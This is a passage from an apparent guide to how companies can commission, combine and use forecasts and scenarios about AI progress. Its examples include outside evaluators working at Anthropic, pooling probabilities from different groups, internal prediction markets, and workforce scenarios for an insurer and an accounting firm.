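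One council member, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, described his role as guiding research and giving feedback on Anthropic's assessments of economic impact. He takes no payment, to stay independent as a researcher, according to *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025). Council members also contributed to Anthropic's work on how governments might respond to AI's economic effects. All of this work concerns the wider economy, and Anthropic has not disclosed whether it also asks the economists about its own hiring or investment.

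An adviser who refuses a fee may still have other ties to the company. Anthropic also gives economists at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute access to Claude and training in how to use it, under a partnership it announced separately. Council member Oeindrila Dube co-directs an initiative at that institute. Such overlaps are common in academic economics, and Anthropic published both arrangements, so readers can judge how much this one matters.

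A consortium lets companies share the cost of studying a question they all face. The networking company Cisco leads the AI Workforce Consortium, which studies how AI is changing jobs in information and communication technology. Cisco's *The AI Workforce Consortium* lists twelve members: Accenture, Cisco, Cornerstone, Eightfold, Google, Honeywell, IBM, Indeed, Intel, Microsoft, Pearson and SAP. Five advisory members come from education and industry bodies. The consortium publishes reports and a catalogue of more than 200 learning recommendations, and its members have committed to training 130 million people over a decade.

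Its first report, in July 2024, found that AI would bring high or moderate change to 92% of the jobs it examined (Cisco, 2024). The second, in September 2025, covered 50 roles in the G7 countries. Two members, Cornerstone and Indeed, supplied a year of job advertisements for it (Cisco, 2025). A single employer would struggle to assemble this data. But an advertisement shows which skills an employer wants now and reveals little about how many people it will want in 2030. Members can't easily fill the gap by comparing their hiring plans, because competitors that do so risk breaking competition law.

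The members also benefit if employers conclude that nearly every technology worker needs retraining. Google and Microsoft sell AI, Pearson sells courses, and Accenture, which analysed the data for the first report, helps companies adopt AI. The 92% figure may still be right, but "moderate" change is a broad category, and an employer should find out what it includes before buying any courses. In 2024 the consortium's advisers included the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, which had a reason to question the employers' view. It is not among the current advisory members.

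### Consultancies and embedded evaluators

Consultancies probably see more of ordinary companies' plans than other outsiders do. They publish general advice, as BCG does for chief executives, but keep their work for individual clients private. The clearest public case concerns the safety of an AI developer's models, not its business plans.

In September 2026 Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture agreed that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. The evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic wanted Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which comes from helping them deploy it. Accenture could therefore hurt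 that deployment work if it found a leading model unsafe. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has fewer commercial ties. It can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI developers and has not taken money from AI companies, though it discloses that it uses large amounts of free computing credit from those companies. It has also examined how much AI is speeding up AI research, which bears directly on timelines.

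A small METR team spent 11 weeks on this question at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

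No outsider could have made this estimate from public data, and Anthropic's public statements gave a slightly different impression. In August the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but a planner at another company would have learned more from "about two".

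In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risks did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now work at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. By then Anthropic had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment, so dropping its critic would have been embarrassing, a pressure that a bank doesn't face when it hires a critic privately.

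### The terms of a commission

METR's agreements with Anthropic are among the few whose terms are public, and an ordinary company could adapt several of them.

The most useful term let METR disclose that Anthropic had made cuts to METR's assessment and whether any finding depended heavily on them, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. METR was also free to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

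Few insurers would let a consultant publish a study of their claims department, but they could let the consultant send the findings directly to their board. The executive who commissioned the study could remove a customer's name or a price, but the consultant would tell the directors what had been removed.

Advisers also have to limit who sees confidential information within their own offices. METR sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). An insurer could ask for the same precautions from a consultancy that also works for its competitors. The insurer could also describe the claims centre without naming the city, so that 2,000 people would not learn from a lost laptop that their jobs were under review.

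An adviser's fee should not depend on what the adviser concludes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators own no shares in the company they evaluate. A business client can agree on a fixed price, paying part at the start and the rest on delivery. The contract should also rule out bonuses tied to savings, because an adviser who earns a share of the payroll savings has a reason to find that AI will arrive soon.

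Finally, the contract should name an employee who must respond to the outsiders. During the work, this person gets them the documents they need. For its review of the earlier Anthropic report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. After the work, the same person, or a more senior one, should answer the findings in writing. The insurer could use the thirty-day deadline it sets for its internal opponent. Outsiders need this requirement even more than employees do, because they lose their access when the contract ends.

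### Advisers who profit from the answer

Consultancies often sell the work they recommend. Suppose the insurer pays a consultancy $300,000 to advise on whether to automate its claims department. If the consultancy recommends automation, it has a 40% chance of winning a $5 million contract to carry it out. If it recommends waiting, it has no chance. Recommending automation therefore adds $2 million to its expected revenue, nearly seven times the fee. The consultants may be honest, but their employer will still find it easier to promote those who recommend work it can sell.

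The insurer can remove most of this incentive by barring the consultancy from any resulting work for, say, two years. The study would probably cost more, and some firms would refuse to bid for it. With $60 million at stake, the extra cost is likely to be worth paying. A weaker alternative is to let the consultancy bid for the resulting work but hire a second adviser, barred from bidding, to review its assumptions.

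AI developers have a similar interest in forecasts of their own progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI might handle almost all coding tasks within a year, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*. Anthropic sells AI that writes code, but it also sees its models before anyone else, so a customer who dismissed the forecast as advertising would miss good information. A developer's interest also doesn't always favour a fast forecast. When Anthropic described its own acceleration in a report about risk, the public version made it sound slightly slower than the private one did.

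A customer can test how firmly a developer believes its forecast. If a salesperson tells an insurer that AI agents will settle most motor claims by 2029, the insurer can ask for a probability, record it and compare it with the result. It can also offer to pay for each claim that the agents settle without human help, with no minimum payment. A confident developer should find this attractive. A refusal wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, since the developer has to pay for computing capacity in advance, but it would show that the developer expects the insurer to bear the risk.

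Pooled funding can make an adviser less dependent on any one client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring together the fund's founding members and provide the first money. Insurers could likewise pool money through a trade association to commission one forecast of how quickly AI will change claims handling. No single insurer could then pressure the forecaster by threatening to take its business elsewhere. But insurers would still control the fund, and they are unlikely to use it to study whether their customers will need less insurance.

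## Combining insiders' and outsiders' forecasts

An insurer that asks its own staff, AI researchers and superforecasters the same question about 2030 will probably get three different answers. It should find out why they differ before averaging them, even though this takes much longer than the averaging, because an average can hide an important disagreement.

### The inside view and the outside view

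In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to develop a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. As he and Dan Lovallo recounted in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), each team member wrote down how long the project would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, what had happened to similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, and it took eight more years to finish the project.

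Kahneman and Lovallo called the team's original method the inside view, in which a forecaster considers the plan, the people and the likely obstacles. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. The curriculum expert knew the figures needed for an outside view, but he gave an inside-view estimate like everyone else until Kahneman asked about other teams.

Forecasters can take either the inside or the outside view, whether or not they work for the company. A claims manager takes the outside view when she looks up how late her insurer's last six software projects were. A superforecaster who reads AI papers and works out which insurance claims could be settled by software is taking the inside view, even if he has never worked for the insurer. Hiring outsiders therefore doesn't guarantee an outside view, and a company should ask every forecaster for both.

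Whether the outside view is cautious depends on which cases the forecaster treats as similar. The insurer's old software projects suggest that automation will come late, while the trend in AI test scores suggests that it will come soon. Even choosing between trends can be hard. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, so they underestimated progress when the new trend continued.

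### What each group knows and how it errs

Employees of AI developers see unreleased models and know what their colleagues will try next. But they may have been unusually optimistic before they learned any of this. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of forecasting inside companies, points out that people may choose an employer partly because they are optimistic about its future. Someone who expects rapid progress in AI has more reason than a sceptic to join a company that is trying to build AGI.

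Self-selection can produce a large difference of opinion between insiders and outsiders, even if the insiders have no private information. Suppose that half of 1,000 equally well-informed researchers expect AGI within five years. If 20% of the believers and 5% of the doubters join AI developers, the developers end up with 100 believers and 25 doubters. Even before they learn anything at work, 80% of the developers' researchers expect AGI within five years, compared with 50% of the whole group. A company can partly correct for this by asking insiders what they believed before they took the job and what has changed their minds since.

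The insurer's staff know things that no AI researcher does, such as how often customers dispute a payment. But their interests can bias their forecasts in either direction. A claims handler may hope that automation fails, while the automation project's manager needs it to look promising.

Academic AI experts can judge what a developer says about its technology and don't depend on its success, but few have worked in an insurer's claims department. Superforecasters are good at finding comparable cases and revising their estimates, and they usually have no stake in the answer. However, they rely on public information, and they have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress.

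Overconfidence affects all these groups. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. When asked how AI would rank against human contestants in a major programming competition, people gave ranges so narrow and conflicting that no result could have fallen within more than half of them.

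### Collecting the estimates

The insurer first needs a question whose answer it can check later, such as "In the last three months of 2030, will software settle at least half of our motor claims without an employee approving or changing the payment?" The question "Will AI transform claims handling by 2030?" is too vague to check. The foresight team should also name the person who will check the answer and the records that person will use.

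Each forecaster then writes down a probability in private. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another made strongly correlated bets on company forecasts. Ten people who have already discussed the question may give the insurer closer to three independent opinions than ten.

Next, the forecasters exchange reasons, preferably anonymously, so that nobody defers to the head of claims. The Delphi technique, which researchers at RAND developed for forecasting, organises this exchange in rounds. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used it in *Forecasting AI Progress* to set research priorities. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered four open questions in writing. The organisers merged the answers and sent a summary back for comment, and 12 of the 15 then scored each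 proposal for importance and feasibility. A company that uses the technique should check who drops out between rounds, because a panel can appear to agree when its dissenters have stopped replying.

In the insurer's case, an insider might reveal that software in a trial already settles one in five simple claims. A superforecaster might answer that the company's last three computer systems each took twice as long as planned. Everyone then makes a new private estimate. People should change their numbers only if the reasons persuade them, since the team will combine the estimates anyway.

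Finally, the team records the combined forecast along with each group's estimate, the main reason for it, and what would change the group's mind. If the superforecasters turn out to be right in 2030, the insurer will want to know whether they understood the business better or were just cautious about everything.

### Pooling the probabilities

Suppose that after the second round, the insurer's automation team puts the probability at 60%, the AI experts at 30% and the superforecasters at 10%. The simplest pooling rule is a weighted average, in which each probability *p* has a weight *w* and the weights add up to 1:

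$$P = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + w_3p_3$$

With equal weights, this gives (60% + 30% + 10%) / 3, or 33%.

The other common rule averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 60% means odds of 1.5. The rule averages the natural logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability:

$$L = w_1\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + w_2\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} + w_3\ln\frac{p_3}{1-p_3}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

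The three log-odds are 0.41, −0.85 and −2.20. Their average is −0.88, which converts to 29%.

The insurer might instead give its own team a weight of 0.5, because that team has run the trial, and give the AI experts 0.3 and the superforecasters 0.2.

| Weights for insiders, AI experts and superforecasters | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 29% |
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 41% | 38% |

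The two rules differ most when somebody is nearly certain. If the superforecasters said 1% instead of 10%, the plain average would fall from 33% to 30%, but the log-odds average would fall from 29% to 16%. Log-odds averaging therefore suits forecasters whose track record justifies their confidence. The plain average is safer if someone might write 1% to mean "I doubt it". The team should not accept an answer of 0% when using log-odds, because it makes the pooled result zero however sure the others are.

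In this example, changing the weights moves the result by eight or nine points, while changing the rule moves it by only three or four. The insurer should choose the weights before anyone sees the estimates, or an executive who wants the new claims centre could choose weights that justify it.

The team should also check whether the choice of weights affects the decision. Suppose the centre makes sense only if the probability is below 48%, the break-even point for the ten-year lease. All four results would then favour building it. If the limit were 35%, only equal weights would favour building, and the team would need better evidence about whom to trust.

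There is good evidence that pooling forecasts helps. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects from AI to nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, on the 38 questions settled so far, the median forecast improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. But simply extending the current trend did at least as well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that an analysis of about a million settled questions found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

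### When one number hides two futures

None of the forecasters here puts the chance near the pooled 33%, though a group that all agreed on roughly that number could produce the same result. Using the pooled figure could lead the insurer to build the wrong thing.

Suppose the company would need 1,900 claims staff if software did not settle half the motor claims, but only 1,000 if it did, because the software would probably be settling other kinds of claim too. With a 33% chance of the lower figure, the average is about 1,600. A centre for 1,600 people would be 300 desks short in the first case and have 600 empty desks in the second. A smaller centre that the company could extend later looks better, but nobody would think of it if the board saw only the average.

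Splitting the question can show what the groups disagree about. The team could ask how likely it is that software will be able to settle half the claims by 2030, and how likely the company is to let it do so if it can. Multiplying the two answers gives the overall probability. The insiders might say 80% and 75%, or 60% overall; the AI experts 75% and 40%, or 30%; and the superforecasters 50% and 20%, or 10%.

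In that case, most of the disagreement is about what the company, its customers and its regulators will accept, so another AI benchmark would do little to settle it. The foresight team should write one scenario in which software pays claims by itself and another in which capable software still needs a person's approval.

A single number is enough if the groups expect the same kind of future and the same decision is best across their estimates. If they expect different futures that call for different decisions, the company should turn those futures into scenarios. Sarma and colleagues similarly think that structured disagreement matters more than consensus, and that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values.

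### Internal prediction markets

A company can also pool its employees' knowledge through an internal prediction market, where they buy and sell contracts worth, say, one point if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.6 implies a probability of about 60%. An employee who thinks the true figure is 40% can expect to profit by selling, which pushes the price down. The lending company Upstart commissioned a report on the idea from outside forecasters, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021).

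The best evidence comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who obtained trading records from Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials. The version they published in 2015, also called *Corporate Prediction Markets*, refers to Koch only as Firm X.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
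| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 invited employees |
| Number who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Quarterly company goals | Weekly car sales, new car features | Economic data, commodity prices, politics |
| Rewards | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
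| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

Squared error penalises a few large misses more than many small ones. The markets beat the experts at all three companies, although the Ford comparison covers only 78 sales forecasts and the difference there could be due to chance. Ford's was the fairest test, because its experts made official forecasts that the company used to plan production. At Google and Koch, the researchers inferred the experts' forecasts from the ranges and thresholds the experts chose when setting up the questions.

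The Ford results also support combining the two sources. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz used both forecasts to explain actual sales, the market's forecast received a weight of 0.67 and the expert's 0.38. The expert evidently knew something the traders did not, so Ford would have lost information by replacing either forecast with the other.

In Google's records, members of a project team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and were more likely than others to bet on success. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and traded more profitably. These engineers knew the company well, but most had no stake in the project. The insurer could likewise ask its underwriters and IT staff about the automation project, as well as the people who run it.

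Optimism at Google was strongest in forecasts of whether projects would finish on time. It rose briefly after the share price rose and was higher among new employees. The bias faded over the two and a half years, as experienced traders bet against it and less successful ones dropped out. If a company runs a market for only one quarter, the bias may not have time to fade.

Employees in Google's prediction market bet heavily against a hiring goal that the company had missed for six quarters. At a meeting afterward, a senior executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing." Managers changed the plan and hired someone the next quarter. Elsewhere, Cowgill and Zitzewitz learned of four cases in which senior managers closed or restricted markets that had forecast trouble with a project. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes companies'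 overall record with these markets as mixed.

A market on 2030 would also take much longer to resolve than these companies' markets did. Ford's sales questions resolved every week and Google's goals every quarter, so traders soon learned whether they were right. Few employees will study a question that pays out in four years, by which time they may have left. The insurer could instead ask whether software will settle 30% of simple claims by June 2027, then set a harder target for the next period. Traders would gain experience, and the company would start to see whose judgement deserved more weight.

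### Recent track records

Insiders and AI experts look like better forecasters after the past eighteen months. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with what had happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who had read the leaders' six-month predictions as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

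Forecasts missed by the most in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI specialists, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

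Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on national output or employment by now. That result may be more relevant to an employer planning its workforce.

Not all forecasts underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts of AI test scores at the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points, but were close on most of the others.

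Company leaders do much worse in a stricter tally, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which counted only one success among five settled predictions. The failures included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions. It also fails any prediction that misses its deadline, while Todd gives credit for being roughly right.

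Whether a delay matters depends on the decision, and Todd's rule of thumb does not show how delays grow over longer periods. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a software supplier promises automatic claims handling within four years. If such promises run up to a year late, the software will arrive by the end of 2031. If they take up to three times as long as promised, it could arrive as late as 2038. The insurer's new centre would pay for itself by 2036, so software arriving in 2031 could ruin the investment, while software arriving in 2038 might leave it unharmed. Eighteen months of results are not enough to show which pattern is right.

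### How much one fast period proves

The 2022 tournament allows a rough test of how much a company should change its weights. On four questions about AI, experts had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Three of the questions were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

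Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly each result favours the experts' view of AI. The ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, the insurer could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who got that wrong would probably get all four wrong. In the extreme case, where nothing else mattered, the four results would count as one and favour the experts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. Todd's examples overlap in the same way.

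In the tournament, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast for 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

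Forecasters have also changed direction before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks a group of forecasters who moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, everyone who changed their dates except Todd moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their dates moved them earlier. A company that had reset its weights at the end of 2025 would have done so just before this reversal.

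The record is also better on technical questions than on politics and culture. Cleo Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in writing and then act as agents, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo argues that politics and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that forecasters are worse at predicting them.

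The insurer therefore has a reason to give AI insiders and experts more weight on what software will be able to do in the next year or two. It has much less reason to favor them on whether customers will accept an automatic refusal, since a complaints manager may know more about that than anyone at an AI laboratory. If the insurer splits the question, it can weight the forecasters differently for each part.

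The groups' forecasts are changing, too. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was also slightly earlier than the experts'. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by almost twice as much as experts had. A company that gives superforecasters less weight because they expected slow AI progress may be adjusting for an error that many of them have already fixed.

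Even these forecasts quickly became outdated. Panellists expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

### AI systems as forecasters

A company can now add AI systems to its panel. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, has several models search for current information and make forecasts, and another model weigh their reasoning. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'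 work, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

A live contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference well within chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual system. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

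In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the ten best did. Adding forecasters helps only if they know something, so a company that pools every available opinion can end up with a worse forecast.

AI systems are attractive mainly because they are fast and cheap. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) estimates that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer the insurer's question every Monday. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes a dashboard of catastrophic risk estimates from a group of models (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

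However, the contests mostly use short-range questions. One question in *FutureEval Spring Results* asked for the average price of petrol in the United States in April 2026. Researchers could test longer-range forecasts on past events, but the AI may have seen the answers, and *AI forecasting in 2026* treats such tests as unreliable for that reason. Alexander also lists conditional forecasts as an unsolved challenge. Companies need those most, because they have to compare the likely results of building and not building the claims centre.

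The insurer should begin with questions that will settle within a few months and compare the systems' answers with its staff's. It should also check whether it can share the details safely, since a question about closing a claims centre reveals that somebody is considering it. If it asks ten systems that run on the same underlying model, it should count their answers as roughly one opinion, as it would with ten colleagues who had already discussed the question.

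## Building scenarios and rehearsing them

Companies can use published AI scenarios instead of writing their own. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, which draws on the views of chief strategy officers, describes four versions of 2030 that differ in how far AI advances and how well workers' skills keep up. Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* (2026) gives executives another four scenarios, including one in which the techno-optimists are right and one in which an AI catastrophe occurs.

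Scenario sets like these are an easy way to start a conversation, but they share the weakness of Shell's first scenarios, which managers could not use. A chief executive can find all four plausible and still not know which budget line to question. The Axios writer also calls the first scenario "my dominant assumption", which makes it a forecast without a probability.

### The ghost scenario

A scenario is more useful if it contradicts something the company already believes. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, uses the term "ghost scenario" for these existing beliefs, the often unstated assumptions about the future on which the company's current strategy and investments rest. The article follows two companies that started with their ghost scenarios: the Finnish food company Fazer and Unum Limited, the British arm of an American insurer.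 A manager from each company co-wrote the article.

Fazer first asked what it would do if its sales or margins fell sharply. Its planners found these questions too self-centred because they started from the damage to Fazer rather than its causes. The planners then interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the managers agreed the business held, many about raw materials. With the management team, they chose three or four to focus on, although 20 senior staff still worked through eight at a two-day workshop in March 2024. Within two months of starting, the planners had about six scenarios, and they dropped a few that were not distinctive enough. One scenario, in which the world failed to limit climate change, led Fazer to ask where its crops would grow. Until then, it had mostly thought of climate change as a reason to cut its own emissions.

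Unum's case is more relevant to AI timelines. The company provides income protection and other employee benefits to more than 2.8 million people in Britain, so its business depends on how many people British companies employ. In January 2025 its strategy team identified the ghost scenario from a survey of executives, interviews, board minutes and strategy documents. The executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with AI causing moderate disruption to jobs.

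The team sorted the assumptions into 15 topics and collected evidence for and against each. A one-day workshop in February included staff from several departments, a public affairs consultancy and an executive who had recently worked for a close competitor. Small groups received pairs of cards with opposing statements. One might be that AI creates high-skilled jobs, and the other that AI causes widespread job losses. Each group had to map a chain of events that could plausibly lead to a given outcome by 2040, ten years after the end of the strategy Unum was preparing.

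The finished scenarios tested assumptions about whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create them and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. They didn't require anyone at Unum to say when AGI would arrive. In March the executives received the ghost scenario and three alternatives as written stories and three-minute AI-generated videos, in time to test the draft strategy before it went to the board in May.

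Both companies used language models for research and drafting. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that this cut the time spent on the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. Unum's staff asked the models for arguments for and against each assumption, with links, and then read the original documents. Fazer had outside experts review its drafts. Ramirez and colleagues name no investment or hiring plan that either company changed as a result, so the cases are stronger evidence of the method's speed than of its effectiveness.

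### Three futures for an accounting firm

A hypothetical accounting firm has 600 professional staff, and its plan is based on needing 650 by 2031. The foresight team reads the plan and a year of board minutes, interviews the partners and lists a dozen assumptions, including that clients will keep paying by the hour.

For each assumption, the team asks how much of the plan would fail if it were false, and what reason the partners have to believe it. The assumption about interest rates matters a great deal, but the partners already review it every quarter. Nobody has examined two other assumptions that matter at least as much: that most tax returns will need a junior accountant's work, and that the audit regulator will require people to test a client's records. The team writes three scenarios that challenge these assumptions to different degrees.

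In the slow scenario, software prepares simple tax returns by 2028. But clients' records still arrive late and incomplete, and the firm's liability insurer wants a person to check every return. Audits change little. Even so, the firm needs 80 fewer people than it planned. A slow scenario for AI should not copy the current plan, because companies have barely begun to use what AI can already do. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* argues that no business-as-usual scenario exists, since even wide use of current systems can change the nature of work.

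In the fast scenario, AI agents turn a client's bank records into a finished tax return by mid-2028. A year later, the regulator accepts audit tests run by software alone. Clients refuse to pay by the hour for either service, and many also take their simpler questions to the software.

In the uneven scenario, tax work changes just as quickly. But in 2028 auditing software at another firm misses a large fraud, so the regulator requires a named person to examine every significant judgement in an audit. Clients who don't know whether to trust their own software buy more advice.

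| Professional staff needed in 2031 | Current plan | Slow | Fast | Uneven | Halfway between slow and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 300 | 240 | 60 | 60 | 150 |
| Audit | 200 | 180 | 60 | 200 | 120 |
| Advice | 150 | 150 | 90 | 180 | 120 |
| Total | 650 | 570 | 210 | 440 | 390 |

Staffing the firm halfway between the slow and fast scenarios would not prepare it for the uneven one, even though the totals are fairly close, at 390 and 440. If the uneven scenario came about, the firm would have 90 too many tax specialists, 80 too few auditors and 60 too few advisers.

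The partners will want to know which scenario is most likely, but in the method that Fazer and Unum used, a scenario only has to be plausible. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI developers together with civil society, similarly recommends scenarios in *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* because they give people a concrete future to discuss in place of "an abstract debate about probabilities". Even so, when the Partnership invited 46 leaders from AI laboratories, unions and elsewhere to work through two very different AI futures in July 2026, they disagreed sharply about how likely each one was, according to its *Planning for More Than One Future*. The accounting firm can pass the question of likelihood to its forecasters, who can put a probability on a checkable part of a scenario, such as the regulator's new rule.

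### Choosing signposts

A signpost is an observable event that shows which scenario is coming about. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) describes a "blitz" of new signals about AI over the previous six months, often pointing in very different directions. A team that chooses its signposts after reading the news can find support for any scenario, so the accounting firm should choose them when it writes the scenarios.

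| Would the firm expect this by the end of 2029? | Slow | Fast | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents complete nine in ten of the firm's trial tax returns without correction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Five of the twenty largest clients demand a fixed price per return | No | Yes | Yes |
| The regulator accepts audit tests run by software alone | No | Yes | No |
| An AI model sets a new record on an accounting exam | Yes | Yes | Yes |

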